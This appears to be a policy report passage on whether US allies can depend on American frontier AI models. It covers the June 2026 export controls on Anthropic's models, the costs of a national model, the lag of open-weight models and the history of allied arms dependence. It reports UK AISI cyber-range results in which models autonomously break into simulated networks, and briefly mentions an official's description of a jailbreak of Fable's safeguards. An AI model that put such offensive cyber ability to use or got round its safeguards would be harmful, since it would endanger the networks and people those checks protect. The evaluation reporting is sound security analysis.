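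The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which collected these reactions, proposed checking whether the institute got Anthropic's next model before launch. It apparently did, since the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. The skipped test in September therefore looks like an exception, but it also showed that Britain had early access by custom and that Anthropic could skip a model without explaining why.

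### Washington's consent

In the spring, before any export control existed, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had security concerns and also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

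The worry about capacity should trouble allies more, because it applies even to allies that Washington trusts. If Anthropic can serve only a limited number of users, a Japanese or Canadian agency is competing with an American one for the same chips. Officials later partly relented. Anthropic says it worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks before its June expansion, which was twice the size of the one the White House had blocked.

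### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and it went to selected users.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

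Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The letter gave no technical detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials described to the company a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Defenders do that every day, and Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do it equally well. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its description is right, ordinary defensive work prompted the control.

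Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to comply with a rule about foreigners, because it had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that requests also reach a model through companies' internal tools, code-management systems and autonomous agents. For example, an agent at a Texas company might pass on a task that a Canadian colleague had started. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

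Some users also kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos among them. It also reports that the order cut off ENISA, which had been offered access but had apparently not begun testing.

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 under a measure meant to keep the model from foreign spies, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency's red teams reportedly lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. The agency may have kept earlier versions under existing arrangements.

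On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. For the next four days, a French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but a power company in France could not.

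The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

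### A private letter in place of a public list

The Commerce Department normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that adds a technical description of it to a list. Exporters can then check whether their product fits the description and whether they need a licence to export it to a given country. Close allies often face lighter requirements than rivals.

Lutnick used a different instrument, an "is-informed letter", in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter can take effect as soon as the company receives it, and the department need not publish it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

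Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knows of no precedent for using them to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, though the withdrawal of the controls may have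 left the court with little to decide.

A weak legal basis for withdrawing access gives a foreign government little protection, because Anthropic switched the models off within hours and lawsuits take months. A published rule would take longer to issue and could exempt allies by name. Allied governments might therefore benefit from lobbying for such a rule, even if they dislike American export controls.

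### A voluntary framework that may work as licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave a group of agencies, including the NSA, 60 days to design classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can offer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

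The scheme is voluntary on paper. Tech Policy Press notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) agrees that the scheme is formally voluntary, but points to the extensive procedures it creates, including the classified tests and the review period.

Critics think the government's role in model releases amounts to licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) uses the term in its title. The main evidence is the treatment of Anthropic and, in the same month, of OpenAI. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 and first released it to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". RUSI's commentary remarks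 that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", which was clear to developers after 12 June.

The charge seems fair as a description of June, although a normal licensing system would be easier to deal with, because applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but on a published statutory basis. The American threshold is classified, so a Japanese minister cannot find out whether the next model will cross it.

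By late 2026 the system was more open in practice than events in June had suggested. Anthropic had released two further versions of Mythos to approved users, and ENISA and the AI Security Institute had received GPT-6 Astra. But the system's rules were no clearer. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the system worked.

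### The CLOUD Act and data held abroad

American law also affects the data that a foreign customer sends to a model. The CLOUD Act, which grew out of a dispute over Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails held in Ireland, lets American authorities demand any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad. The Act can also cover foreign companies that do enough business in the United States.

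Under the Act, investigators still need a warrant or another legal order to obtain a foreign ministry's files. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand if complying would break another country's law. The Act's specific procedure for doing so covers only countries that have signed an agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia have.

If an American company runs a defensive agent's model in a Frankfurt data centre, the private code, network logs and details of unfixed flaws that the agent handles stay in Germany but remain under the company's control. Encryption is the usual way to protect stored files, but it helps less here because the model has to read the code. The company may also have more data to hand over than customers expect. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

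For Britain, Canada and Australia, which already share intelligence with the United States, this is probably a smaller worry than losing the model. An EU agency investigating American spying would see it differently. Running an open-weight model on a government's own computers would avoid both this problem and the kind of remote switch-off that happened in June.

### A cut-off switch or a short dispute

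Some European lawmakers had good grounds for calling Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". Lutnick's first letter made no exception for allies, and the second helped only organisations on an approved list. The controls are no longer in force, but the department can reimpose them. In July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described an alliance in which Washington decided which members could use the most capable cyber models.

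Others can fairly call the episode a brief dispute between the US government and one company. It lasted 18 days, and American customers lost the models on the same evening as everyone else. The danger Lutnick named came from China and Russia, and nothing in the public record suggests that the US government wanted to pressure the UK, Japan or the EU.

The second account is probably more accurate about motives, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If Washington had been punishing one ally, others could hope to stay safe by keeping on good terms with Washington. In June good terms made no difference, because the ban applied to every foreigner and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A hospital whose defensive agent ran only on Mythos 5 would have lost that agent whatever Washington intended.

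The harm to the hospital would have depended on its agent's harness. An agent that could switch to Opus 4.8 would have been weaker for 18 days, while one built around a single model would have stopped working. Contracts and fallbacks can reduce the harm from this kind of cut-off.

Singapore drew a similar lesson. In a written answer on 7 July, MDDI (2026) said that Singapore would maintain partnerships with several providers because export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier models. This approach would have worked during the Anthropic shutdown, since GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout. It would have been less useful to anyone counting on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was holding back at the US government's request. A second American vendor offers good protection against a dispute between Washington and the first, but much less against a change in American policy.

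## What it takes to build a model at home and how far behind it would be

The June cut-off revived the argument about training a model at home. Such a model would keep working even if Washington restricted every American vendor at once. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, told a defence conference that the country should "build some agency" in AI. The cost of training a model depends mostly on how good it has to be. Reaching the frontier would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model that is about five months behind it.

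### The price of a frontier model

The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, cites a forecast that training a frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Any of the countries in this debate could find that much money, but it would cover training only one model. A newcomer would also have to pay for data centres, chips, researchers and failed experiments, and then for training a successor when the first model goes out of date.

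Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated that the whole project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He gave the figure in an interview with Tom Reed on 19 June 2026, a week into the cut-off. It assumes that several rich democracies pool their money, researchers, computing power and influence over supply chains. The project would need roughly 3 million chips of the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell, the processor in many AI data centres. Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion, so a project that began at the end of 2028 would cost twice as much as one that began in mid-2026.

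Leicht calls these figures educated guesses. They are at least similar to what competitors plan to spend, since OpenAI and its partners announced the same sum over the same period for their Stargate data centres. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025 alone, though some of that was for search and cloud services. Middle powers' programmes are much smaller.

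| Programme | Announced money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's allied project (an estimate) | $500 billion over four years | A competitive frontier model |
| Stargate (January 2025) | $500 billion over four years | American data centres for OpenAI |
| South Korea (June 2025) | $75 billion | Sovereign AI in general |
| EU gigafactories (February 2025) | €20 billion | Up to five centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each |
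| Japan's planned national developer (press reports, late 2025) | About ¥1 trillion, or $6 billion, over five years | A large domestic model |
| Mistral, a French AI company (September 2025) | €1.7 billion from investors | The company's models and computing |

These sums are not strictly comparable, because some are public, some are private, and several pay for much more than one model. The chip counts are easier to compare. Five full gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips, a sixth of Leicht's number, and would serve companies and researchers across Europe rather than a single training project.

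South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, which started with five competing teams in August 2025, aims for 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. That may be a sensible target for a chatbot or a translation service, but it is harder to interpret for cyber work, where the missing 5% might include the ability to find undiscovered flaws.

Leicht thinks the allies could afford the full project. The economies on Leicht's list (Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea) produce very roughly $35 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be under 0.4% of their output. But it would be hard to persuade a finance ministry to borrow its share for a speculative project that has no clear customers and that Washington could disrupt. Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree today and thinks the project probably won't happen.

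### What would still come from abroad

Even $500 billion would not buy independence from the United States, because the project would run on American chips. Nvidia would probably welcome another large customer, but the US government might not let it sell. Leicht points out that the government had just cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 because it considered the model's cyber abilities dangerous. It would have little reason to export 3 million chips so that Europeans could build a similar model and use it as they liked. Even if it agreed at first, it could stop deliveries partway through the four years.

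The project would also need American coding agents, at least at the start. AI already does much of the programming at the leading laboratories, so researchers who moved to a European laboratory and lost Codex or Claude Code would work more slowly than their former colleagues. Leicht suggests negotiating temporary access to these tools and using them to build a domestic replacement quickly. That could work, but it would mean asking American companies to help a competitor get started.

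Washington could also retaliate on unrelated matters, for example with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence about Ukraine. No AI policy can protect a country from that. Leicht would therefore prefer middle powers to make themselves necessary to the American AI industry by supplying data centres, advanced manufacturing and other inputs.

Europe has moved in this direction while talking about independence. Legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz notes in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* (2026) that EU member states agreed to join Pax Silica, an American-led chip alliance, and to buy American AI chips. In the same week, the European Commission proposed a law that would keep American-owned providers out of its most sensitive public contracts.

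Data centres are the part Europe could most easily build itself, but they need permits and electricity. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would limit the wait for a project permit to under 12 months in special zones. Barczentewicz objects that the act leaves environmental review unchanged and gives nobody a right to a grid connection, so a data centre could get its permit in a year and then wait several more for power.

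### How the AI Security Institute tests cyber ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements of what the extra money would buy. It uses two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking into a website. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack.

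For the narrow tasks, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

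Nobody can say exactly how much better, because the tests had become too easy. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI has also timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, and relies on experts' guesses for the length of the rest. But the research organisation METR has found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software work in general, so the February figure probably doesn't just reflect AISI's choice of tasks.

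The ranges are longer. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview first completed in April, involves about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That was twice as often as the version AISI tested first. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three out of ten attempts.

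AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company with valuable research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate route for the attacker to find, and it followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run.

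| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the strongest in February 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June) did about as well as those two |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 | GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled |
| Three newer ranges with stronger defences | Mythos 5 (June) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) did about as well |
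| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra solved 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none | No reported success |

The attacks cost little. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

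The result has important limits, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The tests also cover only attacking, so they are a fair guide to how well a red agent would look for weaknesses but a much weaker guide to how well a blue agent would watch a network or apply patches.

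### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on narrow tasks, and one released almost seven months before it on a cyber range called The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks and did worse on the range. AISI concluded that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

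Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was premature in writing in June that open-weight models had closed the gap. In July the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test called ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known vulnerability and must produce a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

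Kimi's next version, the open-weight K3.1 Pro, did much better. It roughly equalled Mythos 5 on three new ranges in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Moonshot launched it in October and released the weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5 came out. A country that lost access to Mythos 5 in June and never regained it could therefore have downloaded a model of similar ability, at least for this kind of attack, before the end of the year. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy.

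AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and finds GLM-5.3 slightly further behind than AISI does. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day of the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects comparable abilities to reach open models during 2027, because those models seem to trail by four to six months.

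All of these models are Chinese. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its July comparison because they were the open-weight models most likely to lead, so Mistral's absence is weak evidence that its models were behind. The United States Studies Centre says that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have spent billions on domestic AI without producing a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones. A model from any of these countries would therefore probably be more than four to seven months behind on cyber work, but these tests do not measure how much more.

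### What a few months' delay costs

The doubling time gives a rough way to convert a lag in months into a difference in ability. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is *g* months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*g*/4.7). This factor is about 1.8 for a four-month lag and 3.3 for an eight-month lag. When the best model can reliably do work that takes an expert eight hours, a model four months behind would manage work that takes an expert about four and a half hours, and a model eight months behind would manage about two and a half hours' worth.

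This example probably understates how much a delay matters now. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the 4.7-month trend, and the same delay puts a model at a greater disadvantage when progress is faster. If the doubling time halved, a model four months behind would be as disadvantaged as one eight months behind in the example.

Being a few months behind can also change results on a complete attack by much more than a factor of two or three. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about four months later in November, never failed.

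Small differences between models matter more in a long attack because a model has to get through every stage. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds 98% of the time on each step will complete the attack in about half its attempts, while one that succeeds 90% of the time will complete it in about one in thirty. Real models can go back and try again, so these figures are only illustrative, but a slightly weaker model can almost always fail to complete the whole attack.

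### Unknown flaws and routine work

Some people in Europe concluded from GLM-5.2 that if Chinese companies could get within a few months of the frontier with less money than Anthropic or OpenAI, Europe could too, and that independence was worth the lag. Barczentewicz considers this a dangerous mistake, at least in security. Defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one way in, and their best hope of overcoming this disadvantage is to have better tools than attackers.

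If the best closed model can find a certain flaw in hospital software in January and open-weight models can find it in June, a hospital with access to the closed model has five months to get the flaw repaired before criminals can find it with an open-weight model. A hospital that relies on a national model only as good as the open-weight ones can't find the flaw until June, when criminals can find it too. If the national model is weaker, the criminals can find it first. Defenders need a lead over attackers in finding unknown flaws, and training an average model doesn't give a country that lead.

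Five months is also short compared with the time people take to fix software, so a country that could not get patches written would waste much of its early access.

The danger has so far arrived more slowly than officials feared. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This only slightly weakens the argument that every month is decisive, because the strongest results on Zero Energy and the newest open-weight models came later.

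Much everyday defence doesn't depend on finding unknown flaws. Martin also describes security evaluations over the summer in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An older model can look for exposed passwords, and it can probably also sort alarms, check whether a server has last week's patch and write a summary for the person on duty. The British government's trial found that near-frontier models did comparably well at scanning code.

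Barczentewicz accepts this for other kinds of work. He uses small open models in a legal research system but keeps the best American models for programming and for checking the small ones. He warns that adapting a weaker model takes time and expertise, which can cost more than the cheaper tokens save. This will matter less for a national agency that runs the same check on thousands of servers every day than for one researcher.

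The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy was similarly ordinary. It repeated its call for fast patching, this time within hours, and told organisations to take systems off the internet that don't need to be there and to replace passwords with passkeys where possible. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that did not meet existing security standards.

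### Whether falling prices close the gap

Open-weight models are cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI found that a full 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. There is little reason to pay that difference for jobs that a cheap model can already do reliably.

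For harder jobs, the saving may be worthless. A defender could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, but if the model lacks the ability to do the job, all 70 runs may fail. Larger budgets seem to help the strongest models most. AISI expects performance on its ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, so a rich attacker with a frontier model could pull further ahead of a defender with an older one.

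Hosting an open-weight model is also affordable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) puts the earlier Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fit in the memory of about 15 Blackwell chips with 192 gigabytes apiece. A national service running thousands of agents would need far more chips, but nowhere near the 3 million in Leicht's estimate.

Falling prices therefore make last year's abilities available to nearly everyone, including attackers. Training the best model remains expensive, because the leading companies keep spending more and their models keep improving. Leicht estimates this effect at an extra $100 billion for every six months of delay.

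A country that downloads a model also gets only the abilities the developer chose to release. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. That was a responsible precaution, and the model still matched Mythos 5 on three ranges. But a national red team might need that ability, and would then have to retrain the model or do without.

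### The case for building anyway

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, are prominent advocates of a European AI industry. Mensch's company would profit from one, but the June cut-off gave their argument more force. Leicht states the logic most clearly: any strategy other than owning a frontier model is a bet that the Americans will keep selling theirs, or that somebody else will keep giving away models nearly as good. A country that cannot accept that risk has to build its own, whatever the price.

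The United States Studies Centre thinks Australia would waste its money on building its own model, because Australia has few advantages in training models, and in national security the quality of the model and the speed of access matter a great deal. The Centre thinks Australia would do better to invest in critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data, and to press Washington for priority access. Barczentewicz has a similar plan for Europe, which he wants to host so much American computing that cutting Europe off would also hurt American customers.

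He is particularly critical of the top security tier in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. That tier would effectively exclude American-owned providers, which could leave European defence and intelligence agencies with weaker models than their opponents use. The proposal allows exceptions at some levels when there is no adequate alternative, but an agency might first have to hold a public tender and show that it failed. A few months of tendering could wipe out the better model's advantage for an agency trying to find a flaw before an attacker does.

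The evidence so far favours the opponents of a national frontier model. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, which put it behind by a factor of about 1.3, assuming a doubling time of 4.7 months. Even if Washington cut off access completely, Australia could use an open-weight model and be behind by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.8. A home-built model would reduce that gap only if it were better than the best open-weight model, and no middle power has yet built one that is.

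The case for building would become stronger if free models stopped being released. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the makers of GLM could decide to keep their next models closed, or Beijing could force them to. After a year without a replacement, the copies that countries already had would be almost six times further behind by the same measure. A middle power that had kept a capable training team could then start building its own replacement. Keeping that option open is a better justification for projects like South Korea's than the hope of catching OpenAI, and such a team costs far less than $500 billion. The team would also help with the risk that a model trained in China contains hidden flaws, which no capability score measures.

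## What earlier dependence on allied suppliers teaches

Middle powers relied on foreign suppliers for critical technology long before the June 2026 cut-off. Since the 1960s, American allies and partners have depended on them for nuclear missiles, fighter aircraft, satellite signals, cipher machines and cloud computing. The countries that did well usually had skilled staff of their own, something the supplier wanted, and enough time to switch. Several of the cases are British because Britain has depended heavily on allied suppliers and its auditors have documented the results in detail.

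### Skybolt and Polaris: the supplier cancels

In 1960 Britain dropped Blue Streak, its own nuclear missile, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. The terms were generous: the United States would pay for all the development and charge Britain only for the missiles it bought. In return, according to Brookings' *Skybolt Air-Launched Ballistic Missile (AGM-48A)*, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, secretly offered President Eisenhower a submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Britain had nothing else in development that could replace Skybolt, and British officials said so when they were warned about relying on a single weapon.

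Skybolt's first five test launches failed and its cost rose. The United States already had other missiles that could do the job, so President Kennedy cancelled it in late 1962. Britain had no alternative and, as RUSI's *Bahamian Rhapsody* puts it, might have become the first nation to leave the "nuclear club".

Macmillan and Kennedy met in the Bahamas that December. According to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy offered to split the remaining cost of developing Skybolt or to sell Britain the Hound Dog, a missile that American bombers already carried. Macmillan refused both and asked for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles without warheads. Britain would make the warheads, build the submarines and assign them to NATO, except when it decided that "supreme national interests"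 were at stake.

Macmillan's political weakness probably helped him. More than 100 Conservative MPs had signed a motion urging him to keep Britain an independent nuclear power. Kennedy did not want Macmillan's government to collapse, partly because he hoped it would take Britain into the European Economic Community. Britain also had its own warhead designers and a shipyard with experience of nuclear submarines, so it mainly lacked the missile. Its bombers could provide its nuclear deterrent until the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in June 1968, five and a half years later.

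In Polaris, Britain got a better weapon than the one it had lost. The Treasury expected four submarines to cost £314 million by the early 1970s, and Britain avoided spending about $800 million on missile development. The defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, told the Commons that the government had considered all-British weapons but preferred Polaris on grounds of time and cost (Hansard, 1963). According to a RUSI publication, it is doubtful that Britain could have afforded to develop both the submarines and the missiles alone.

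Britain has depended on the United States for its nuclear missiles for more than sixty years. As a result, according to UK Parliament's *UK nuclear deterrent report published* (2009), Britain had to choose the size of the missile compartment in its next submarines before the United States had designed the next missile. The dependence also hurt Britain diplomatically early on, when President de Gaulle of France vetoed its entry to the European Community in January 1963 and gave the Polaris deal as one of his main reasons.

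### The F-35: shared software and spare parts

Britain tried to secure better terms in advance when it joined the American F-35 fighter programme. It committed $2 billion in 2001 and received 25% of the voting rights on design and development. The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) estimates that British companies make at least 15% of every F-35 by value, although Britain is buying under 5% of them. These companies have won £22 billion of contracts.

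British officials also wanted "operational sovereignty", meaning the ability to use, maintain and modify the aircraft without asking Washington. In March 2006 the procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told Congress that Britain would not sign the next agreement without it. Australia made the same threat, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. Two months later President Bush and Tony Blair agreed that Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair*, 2006). Britain signed later that year. When asked, Drayson said the technology transfers included source code, according to DefenceTalk.

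In late 2009 the F-35 programme's head of international affairs said that no partner would get the aircraft's source code, and "that includes everybody". Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues (2010) asked in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* what other countries could expect if the United States treated Britain, its closest ally, this way.

Britain shares a laboratory with Australia and Canada where the three countries write their own mission data for the F-35. These files describe the threats the aircraft may meet. The three countries cannot rewrite the aircraft's main software. The National Audit Office calls the laboratory a core part of Britain's freedom of action, although it is on an American air base in Florida.

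Partner countries have even less independence over spare parts. The US government owns every spare in the global pool, including those stored at the British base in Norfolk, until a partner country fits it to an aircraft. The pool has grown more slowly than the world's F-35 fleet. In 2024 British F-35s were able to fly at least one of their seven types of mission about half as often as the Ministry of Defence wanted, and all seven about a third as often.

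The Americans are only partly to blame for this. Other countries' aircraft of the same type, mostly flown by the US Marine Corps, use the same pool. Yet over the winter of 2024–25 the British rate for flying at least one mission was about three-fifths of the worldwide rate. The ministry says this is partly because it prepares only the aircraft it plans to fly. But the auditors also found a serious shortage of British engineers. The ministry had planned for 12 engineers per aircraft and forgotten to allow for holidays, sickness and guard duty. In 2023 it approved 168 more, but it does not expect to have them all until 2028.

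Britain has also delayed some of the equipment that would make it more independent. In 2016 it approved £151 million for a building to check that the aircraft's stealth coating still works. In 2021 it halted construction for three years to save £82 million, knowing that the delay would cost more in the end. The building will not open until the 2030s, and in the meantime Britain plans to send two aircraft a year to Italy for checks. A finance ministry might also delay funding a fallback AI model, because it seems unnecessary until the main one stops working.

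Israel got much more freedom with the F-35 than Britain did. The War Zone's *Israel Is Getting a Single F-35 Test Jet Unlike Any Other* describes how it won the right to add its own command software on top of the standard programming, overhaul the aircraft at home and fly a special jet for testing changes. The United States had at first refused to let Israel integrate its own electronic warfare systems. The article suggests that Israel's long record of modifying American aircraft without leaking their secrets helped change American officials' minds. Its political support in Washington must have helped too.

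Money does not explain the difference, because Israel planned to buy at most 75 of the aircraft and Britain has promised to buy 138. Even Israel needs American approval and engineers. In April 2026 it agreed to pay for an $11.4 million contract for Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, to continue modifying the software until 2030, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications for Israel's F-35I Adir*.

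Other countries' manufacturers also protect their code. India bought Rafale fighters from France but did not get the source code for the radar, mission computer or electronic warfare equipment. Gupta says India therefore needs French permission for any substantial change, including adding Indian weapons.

### Galileo: Europe builds its own, and Britain loses its share

European governments decided in the 1990s that they should not rely entirely on GPS, the American military's satellite navigation system. They approved their own system, Galileo, in 1999 and planned to open it in 2008. By the mid-2010s they expected to finish it in 2021. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* gives the original budget for Europe's navigation projects as $5 billion and the eventual cost of Galileo alone as $11 billion. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo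 programme's development and validation phase* (2009) attributes much of the early trouble to inadequate management.

Galileo, which most new phones use, gives Europe a navigation service that Washington cannot switch off. But it has not replaced GPS. When a ground fault stopped Galileo for about a week in July 2019, few people noticed because their devices went on using GPS.

The University of Sussex puts Britain's contribution to Galileo at £1.2 billion, and British companies helped build the system. After the Brexit vote, the EU decided that Britain, as a non-member, could not have full access to the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. The Centre for European Reform's *Moving on after Galileo* explains that this signal should keep working even if an enemy jams all the others. In late 2018 Britain gave up on using the signal for defence or critical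 infrastructure. British phones still receive the open signal, but British industry has lost its place in developing the system.

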